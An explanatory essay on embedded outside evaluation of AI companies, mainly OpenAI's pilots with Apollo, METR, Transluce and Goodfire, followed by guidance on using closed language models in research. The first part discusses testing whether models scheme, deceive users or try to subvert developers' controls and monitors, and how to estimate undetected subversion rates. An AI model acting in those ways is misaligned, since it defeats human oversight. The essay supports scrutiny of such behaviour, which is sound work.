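After the Hugging Face incident, the heads of several AI companies promised or supported closer scrutiny. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who typically work in a company's offices and have access to its internal systems, staff and documents. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

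On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent, control what they write, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose disagreements.
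3. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only to protect a few interests, such as security and customers' data, and only for a limited time.
4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators need funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including one-on-one conversations with staff.

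The forum wants companies to combine embedded evaluation with broader access for other researchers, because even a good programme would admit only a handful of organisations.

Four days later, OpenAI said outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

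### OpenAI's four agreements

The partners and some of the terms became public in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations, each with a different subject:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
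| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, mainly to monitor and debug training | Findings chiefly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, a handful of models |

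These terms give outsiders material that no API provides. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and read the monitoring records. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of all four organisations, though he thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That work may well make the models safer, but it isn't an independent audit if its main readers are the people who trained them.

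Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions of access. From early December, Transluce's staff can use at least one model that OpenAI has kept for internal use, read the models' raw reasoning, and review many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

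Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its users, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full findings, but it could not tell the public. This ban falls well short of the forum's third condition, since the July incident involved internal models.

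According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs aren't available, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a finding, but it can't demand a redaction merely because the finding is unfavourable.

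NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. Employees are unlikely to report anything awkward under this rule.

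OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. These points are reasonable for a pilot, but Altman's pledge mentioned no such limits. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the forum's letter two months earlier in a personal capacity. Transluce evidently thought limited access was better than none. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details aren't settled.

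### Apollo's narrowed pilot

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the full assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and accused Apollo of trying to influence decisions during ongoing talks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements.

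The two accounts may be compatible. OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints for a first stage, which gave it wide discretion, and Chen spoke only of initial access. But a narrow first stage is a problem if the four months end before the second stage begins. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

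The claims that Apollo was supposed to test show how much the scope matters. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make all four with confidence:

| Claim | Could one part of one training run test it? |
|---|---|
| Training didn't reward subversion | Only for that part |
| Strong tests found no tendency towards subversion | Only for checkpoints from that run |
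| Models never attempted subversion in internal use | No, this needs records of internal use |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Partly, if Apollo can test the monitors |

All four claims are general, so a single counterexample from a small part of the training could disprove one of them, but finding none there would do little to support it. Nightingale similarly calls the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" in a memo that Faisal quotes. Apollo and OpenAI were still in talks as of 5 December.

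### What governments require

Governments have begun to require outside assessment, but the rules leave companies much of the choice. Charnock and colleagues summarise three of them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. California's SB 53 requires developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. As summarised in the paper, none of these rules gives an evaluator the access a senior employee has.

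The US federal government has also influenced the voluntary programmes. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. Government testers are a possible alternative to evaluators whom companies choose. OpenAI already works with the American testing centre CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. But according to Faisal, it has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. If that is true, it is also a reason to build that capacity. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take serious unresolved concerns to a government body. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes instead go to OpenAI's executives and the foundation's safety committee.

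### Security, secrecy and the value of access

Companies have legitimate security reasons to limit outsiders' access. The versions that evaluators use to study misuse may answer any request, so a stolen login could give a criminal a model without safeguards. Deeper access is riskier, because an attacker who compromised it might be able to copy the weights. These risks are a good reason not to send credentials to dozens of universities, but a weaker reason to refuse embedded evaluators, who can work on company devices in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues count this added security among the main benefits of bringing evaluators on site.

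Confidentiality is harder to protect on site, where evaluators may overhear conversations or learn how a company trains its models. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators use only the relevant systems, checking what they take away, and making them wait before they join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With strong enough rules, an evaluator might be less likely to take secrets to a rival than an employee who can change jobs at once.

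A company may also fear what the evaluators will find, because their notes could become evidence in court. A judge ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While the assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing to take part. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to tolerate the risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems.

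The exit clause they suggest to reassure companies would do more harm than good, because it could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings come out. The public would then mostly see the assessments that went well, much as Chatbot Arena's visitors saw the best score from several private versions of a model.

Even generous access doesn't guarantee a useful result, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or get the infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in companies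 may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or the companies ignore their findings.

How evaluators choose what to examine matters as much as how much they see. Suppose they read n randomly chosen records of a company's internal agents at work and find no attempt at subversion. The highest rate of subversion that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is approximately:

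highest plausible rate = 3 / n

With 3,000 records, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, so a company whose agents carry out a million tasks might have up to 1,000 undetected attempts. If the company picked the records, the formula doesn't apply, because the company might have left out the worst ones, even by accident. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report says only that evaluators had "access to internal records". Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions, which should help readers judge how far to trust a clean result.

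## When is a closed model a defensible choice, and what should a study report?

A closed model is a defensible choice when the study is about the product, or when people can check the model's output without using the model. It can also be defensible for labelling data if the researchers compare its labels with human ones and save everything it returns. It is a poor choice for explaining why a model behaves as it does.

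### Claims and the access they need

Michaelov and colleagues start from what a paper claims. Suppose a closed model answers 38 of 40 physics questions correctly on 3 May. A paper can report that result without assuming anything about how the model will behave next week. But a paper that concludes the model understands physics assumes something about how it will behave later, as does any paper that credits a model with an ability or trait.

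For claims that go beyond a single occasion, Michaelov and colleagues want researchers to show that the system is clearly identified, stable and available for others to test. They also want researchers to have enough information about it, and how much is enough depends on the goal:

| What the researchers want to claim | Access they generally need |
|---|---|
| A system did this at least once | Text output |
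| A model gets this score on a dataset | Text output, or probabilities if the test compares sentences |
| A model does well on a real-world task | Usually output probabilities, to study its errors and confidence |
| A model has a general ability or bias | Usually output probabilities, sometimes training data |
| One model scores higher than another on a dataset | Text output, often with probabilities |
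| One model is more robust or capable than another | Output probabilities, sometimes details of the models' design |
| A design feature, such as the training data, affects behaviour | Details of the design, including training data |
| A model gave a particular output for a particular reason | Details of the design, often with the model's internal activity |

Current APIs provide few of these probabilities and no internal activity, so closed models suit only a few of these goals.

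*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) makes a similar distinction for simulations in which language models play people. If the simulated users of a social network split into hostile camps, the researchers have shown that the simulation can produce polarisation. To argue that the network's feed algorithm is responsible, they have to weaken the algorithm and run the simulation again. A closed model works here because the researchers change the feed, not the model. They should alternate runs between the original and weakened versions of the feed so that an unannounced update to the model would affect both.

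### Checkable solutions and products in use

A closed model is easiest to defend when people can check its solution without using the model. If a model factors 17,947 into 131 × 137, anyone can multiply the two numbers, even after the company has retired the model. The same is true of a mathematical proof written so that a computer can check every step, and the number of failed attempts that came before the proof doesn't affect its validity.

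Failed attempts do matter once a paper makes a claim about the model. Suppose a model solves a problem in 25% of independent attempts. For five attempts:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%

chance that all five succeed = 0.25⁵ = 0.1%

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes both pass@k, which measures whether at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which measures whether all k do. Pass@k is enough for a mathematician who can check every answer. Someone who wants an agent to handle customers unsupervised needs it to succeed every time, and a paper that reports only pass@k would mislead that reader.

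Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models in research on the products people use. The audit of how ChatGPT responds to delusional users had to test ChatGPT, since results from an open-weight model would be poor evidence of what those users encounter. A single harmful reply can be worth reporting because it proves the product can behave that way. Researchers should still explain why they chose the product, and they can't assume next year's version will behave the same way.

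Michaelov and colleagues argue that high published scores alone don't justify choosing a closed model, because outsiders can't tell what produced them. Convenience doesn't justify it either, since hosting companies offer cheap access to open-weight models. A researcher who wants the better labelling tool can test both kinds of model on a few hundred of the study's own texts. If the closed model is clearly better on those texts, that is a much better reason to choose it than its position on a leaderboard.

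### Are closed models unsuitable for evaluation?

A closed model is a defensible choice for evaluation and comparison if researchers use a dated snapshot, repeat their runs, save the outputs and limit their claims to that snapshot. Michaelov and colleagues' strictest conclusion is that closed models are generally unsuitable for these uses and for explaining how models work. That is too strong for evaluation and comparison under these conditions, but it is hard to dispute for explaining how a model works.

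The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers is a counterexample, because both sides learned something true about dated snapshots of the model from text output alone. Michaelov and colleagues allow for this in principle, since they accept text as sufficient for some benchmark scores and rankings in their own checklist.

Stability remains in dispute. Under the checklist, an API model generally counts as stable only if the provider guarantees the complete system, including filters and the method of picking tokens. A dated snapshot usually doesn't meet this standard, but repeating the same runs at the start and end of a project can show whether the service changed noticeably in between.

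Scientists already accept many measurements that nobody can repeat. Baltes and colleagues compare saved model outputs to interview transcripts, because a person might also answer the same question differently two months later. But researchers who repeat a survey can draw new people from the same population and use statistical theory to estimate how much the two samples should differ. A company's next model isn't a second sample from the same population, so results from the old model are a weak guide to how the new one will behave.

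*Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* raises another objection to the strict view. Vilhuber, who checks the reproducibility of papers for a learned society in economics, argues that commercial language models mostly magnify familiar problems. Economists have long used proprietary software and data subscriptions that cost many thousands of dollars. This is a fair point about cost and secrecy, but a team with enough money can usually buy the same data again, while no outsider can buy access to a model its provider has stopped serving.

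Researchers can defend a statement such as "this snapshot agreed with human coders on 90% of these speeches in March". They can also say that one service beat another on the same questions in the same week, but they can't say why. They can't conclude from either result that a company's models are generally good at labelling speeches.

### What the guidelines require

Palmer, Smith and Spirling (2024) state their demand in their title, *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) advise psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise their reporting. Michaelov and colleagues tell researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible, and otherwise to document the closed model's risks and how they addressed them.

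Two detailed checklists are more lenient. Baltes and colleagues wrote one for software engineering. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Nature Human Behaviour, July 2026) presents the other, GUIDE-LLM, which is for the behavioural and social sciences.

| Item | Baltes and colleagues | GUIDE-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | Required | Required |
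| Settings the researchers chose | Required | Required |
| Prompts | Required | Required |
| Repeated runs | Recommended | Report the number |
| Human check of the outputs | Recommended | Report whether and how |
| Raw outputs | Recommended where possible | Optional, for conversations |
| Comparison with an open-weight model | Recommended | Optional, with any other model or method |
| Reason for choosing the model | Recommended | Optional |

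Spirling and McLoughlin both helped to write GUIDE-LLM, yet the justification that Spirling had called for is optional in it, perhaps because it is a consensus document for many kinds of study. One unusual and useful requirement is that researchers disclose funding and other ties to AI companies, including free access to models. This would cover the API credits that OpenAI gives to academics.

Both checklists are too lenient about raw outputs. A team can reconstruct a missing prompt from its code or look up a default setting later, but it can't regenerate a retired model's outputs. A team that uses a closed model should have to publish the raw outputs unless privacy or copyright prevents it.

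The guidelines also differ on what reviewers should do. Michaelov and colleagues think reviewers can reasonably reject a paper that doesn't justify its inferences from a closed model or limit its conclusions accordingly. Baltes and colleagues usually treat missing details as a reason to ask for a revision. They want reviewers to expect "reasonable efforts" and not to reject a study for failing to do the impossible. Their approach seems better when the provider withholds the missing information. But if a paper's main conclusion depends on that information, a revision can't make up for its absence.

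An open-weight comparison isn't always worth the effort. Baltes and colleagues don't expect one when the model plays only a minor part in the study, or when human participants would have to repeat their tasks with a second model. Formal approval of a study's materials doesn't replace such a comparison. Angermeir and colleagues found that badges from ACM, a large association of computer scientists, didn't indicate whether they could reproduce a study, although they managed to rerun only five studies.

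Baltes and colleagues tell reviewers in their guidelines that a study of an opaque system can be valuable, but that researchers must fully disclose their scientific instruments. Taken literally, this requirement would be too strict, as it would rule out labelling texts with a closed model, which nobody outside the company can fully disclose. Elsewhere, they only recommend comparing the closed model's labels with those of an open model. This milder advice makes more sense, because researchers can measure a labelling tool's errors without seeing inside it.

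Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) explain in *Large Language Models* that researchers who use a model's labels to estimate something about the texts can get valid results by adding a small sample of human labels. This applies to both closed and open-weight models.

Forecasting is different because the model's training data may include the outcome, for example when a team asks it to predict from 2019 news reports which companies' shares would rise. Ludwig and colleagues therefore require that the training data don't overlap with the researcher's sample. With a closed model, the safest option is to use a dated snapshot and forecast events that happened after its release.

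### A plan for labelling 5,000 speeches

Suppose a team wants to know whether parliamentary speeches about immigration became more hostile after an election. It has all 5,000 speeches, half from before the election and half from after, and wants a closed model to label each one as hostile or not. (The study and its figures are invented.)

The team first has people label 200 speeches, then uses these to choose a prompt and compare the closed model with an open-weight one. If the open-weight model does about as well, the team should use it for the whole study. Otherwise, the team picks a dated snapshot of the closed model that the provider promises to serve until well after peer review. It then stops changing the prompt before comparing the two periods, so that it can't pick the prompt that gives the most interesting result.

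Two people independently label another 500 speeches, 250 chosen at random from each period, without seeing the dates or the model's labels. They disagree on 40 of them, or 8%, and settle these cases by discussion. Whether 8% is acceptable depends on how often they would disagree by chance, which Krippendorff's α takes into account:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

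If each coder calls a third of the speeches hostile, they would disagree by chance on 2 × 0.33 × 0.67 = 44% of them, so α is 1 − 0.08 / 0.44 = 0.82. Baltes and colleagues report that Krippendorff requires an α of at least 0.8 for reliable data and accepts values from 0.667 to 0.8 only for tentative conclusions.

Next, the team sends all 5,000 speeches to the model three times, on different days and in random order. The order is random because if the team labelled the earlier speeches one week and the later ones the next, a model update in between could create a difference between the periods. The team saves every reply unedited, including refusals and badly formatted answers.

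These are the results of the first run:

| Share labelled hostile | Before the election | After the election | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, all 5,000 speeches | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Model, 500 sampled speeches | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| People, the same 500 speeches | 32% | 34% | +2 points |

The model agrees with the people on 225 of the 250 speeches from each period, or 90%. But before the election it misses 15 hostile speeches and wrongly flags 10, while after the election it misses 10 and wrongly flags 15. The team can correct for this separately in each period:

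corrected share = model's share in all speeches + (people's share in sample − model's share in sample)

This gives 30 + (32 − 30) = 32% before the election and 36 + (34 − 36) = 34% after it. The increase is now 2 points, with a 95% interval of about −4 to +8, so the team can't say that speeches became more hostile. Without the model, the human labels would have given a wider interval, about −6 to +10. Only more human labels can narrow the team's interval much further, because running the model another ten times wouldn't remove errors that it makes every time.

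Finally, the team runs an open-weight model on the same speeches and corrects its results with the same 500 human labels. The two corrected estimates should be close because they share those labels, so a large gap would suggest a mistake in the sample or the code. The team publishes the open model's exact version with a checksum, a short code that identifies the file. Baltes and colleagues give an example in which anyone with suitable hardware can run the matching model with a single command. The fingerprint in OpenAI's replies can't be used to run an earlier version.

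If someone later doubts the result, each part of the team's records can settle some questions and leaves others open:

| What the team records | Doubt it can settle | Doubt it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot name, provider and access route | Which version did the team request? | Did the provider really serve it? |
| Date and time of every request | Did a known update fall within the study? | Were there unannounced changes? |
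| All visible settings, including defaults | Did another team use different settings? | What did the hidden settings do? |
| Final prompt and earlier drafts | Did the wording favour one answer? | Did the provider add its own instructions? |
| Raw outputs | Did the team's program misread or drop any answers? | Would the model give the same answers now? |
| Three full runs | Could random variation explain the result? | Does the model make the same mistake every time? |
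| 500 human labels | Do the model's errors differ between periods? | Is the coders' idea of hostility a good one? |
| Open-weight rerun | Does the finding depend on one company's model? | Do both models share a bias that the human sample missed? |

The human labels matter most for the conclusion about speeches, and the raw outputs are the most urgent to save. Even a perfect record of the settings would not have shown that the 6-point increase was false.

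### What saved outputs can reproduce

Saved outputs let other people reproduce the analysis but not the measurement. In the example, another team could download the model's answers and the human labels, run the code, and get the same 6 points before correction and 2 after. It could also try a different statistical method or count refusals differently. But it couldn't check whether the closed model would label the speeches the same way again.

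Suppose a critic suspects that the closed model labels speeches hostile whenever they name the new interior minister. The critic can use the archive to compare the labels of speeches with and without the name, and have people read the doubtful ones. The direct test is to delete the name and label the speeches again. Once the closed model is retired, the critic can do this only with the open-weight model, which may not share the problem.

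Vilhuber considers API outputs manageable for archives because they are discrete pieces of data, like any other dataset. The archive should contain the prompts, the intermediate responses and the code that processed them. Researchers can also publish a cryptographic hash of their log, which helps to show that nobody has altered the log since, but not that the named model wrote the answers.

Other researchers also need to be able to run the analysis easily. Vilhuber reports that only about 31% of the replication packages in top economics journals include a main script that runs the whole analysis. For the study of speeches, such a script would produce every number in the paper from the raw answers, without calling the API.

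The answers from all three runs would probably fit into less than 100 megabytes, which any research archive can store. The open-weight model is harder to preserve. Hugging Face does not formally guarantee that it will keep the models it hosts, and Vilhuber describes the tools for archiving more than 200 gigabytes as underdeveloped. If a smaller open-weight model labels the speeches nearly as well as a very large one, the team should use the smaller one for the rerun and, if the licence allows, deposit a copy with the data.
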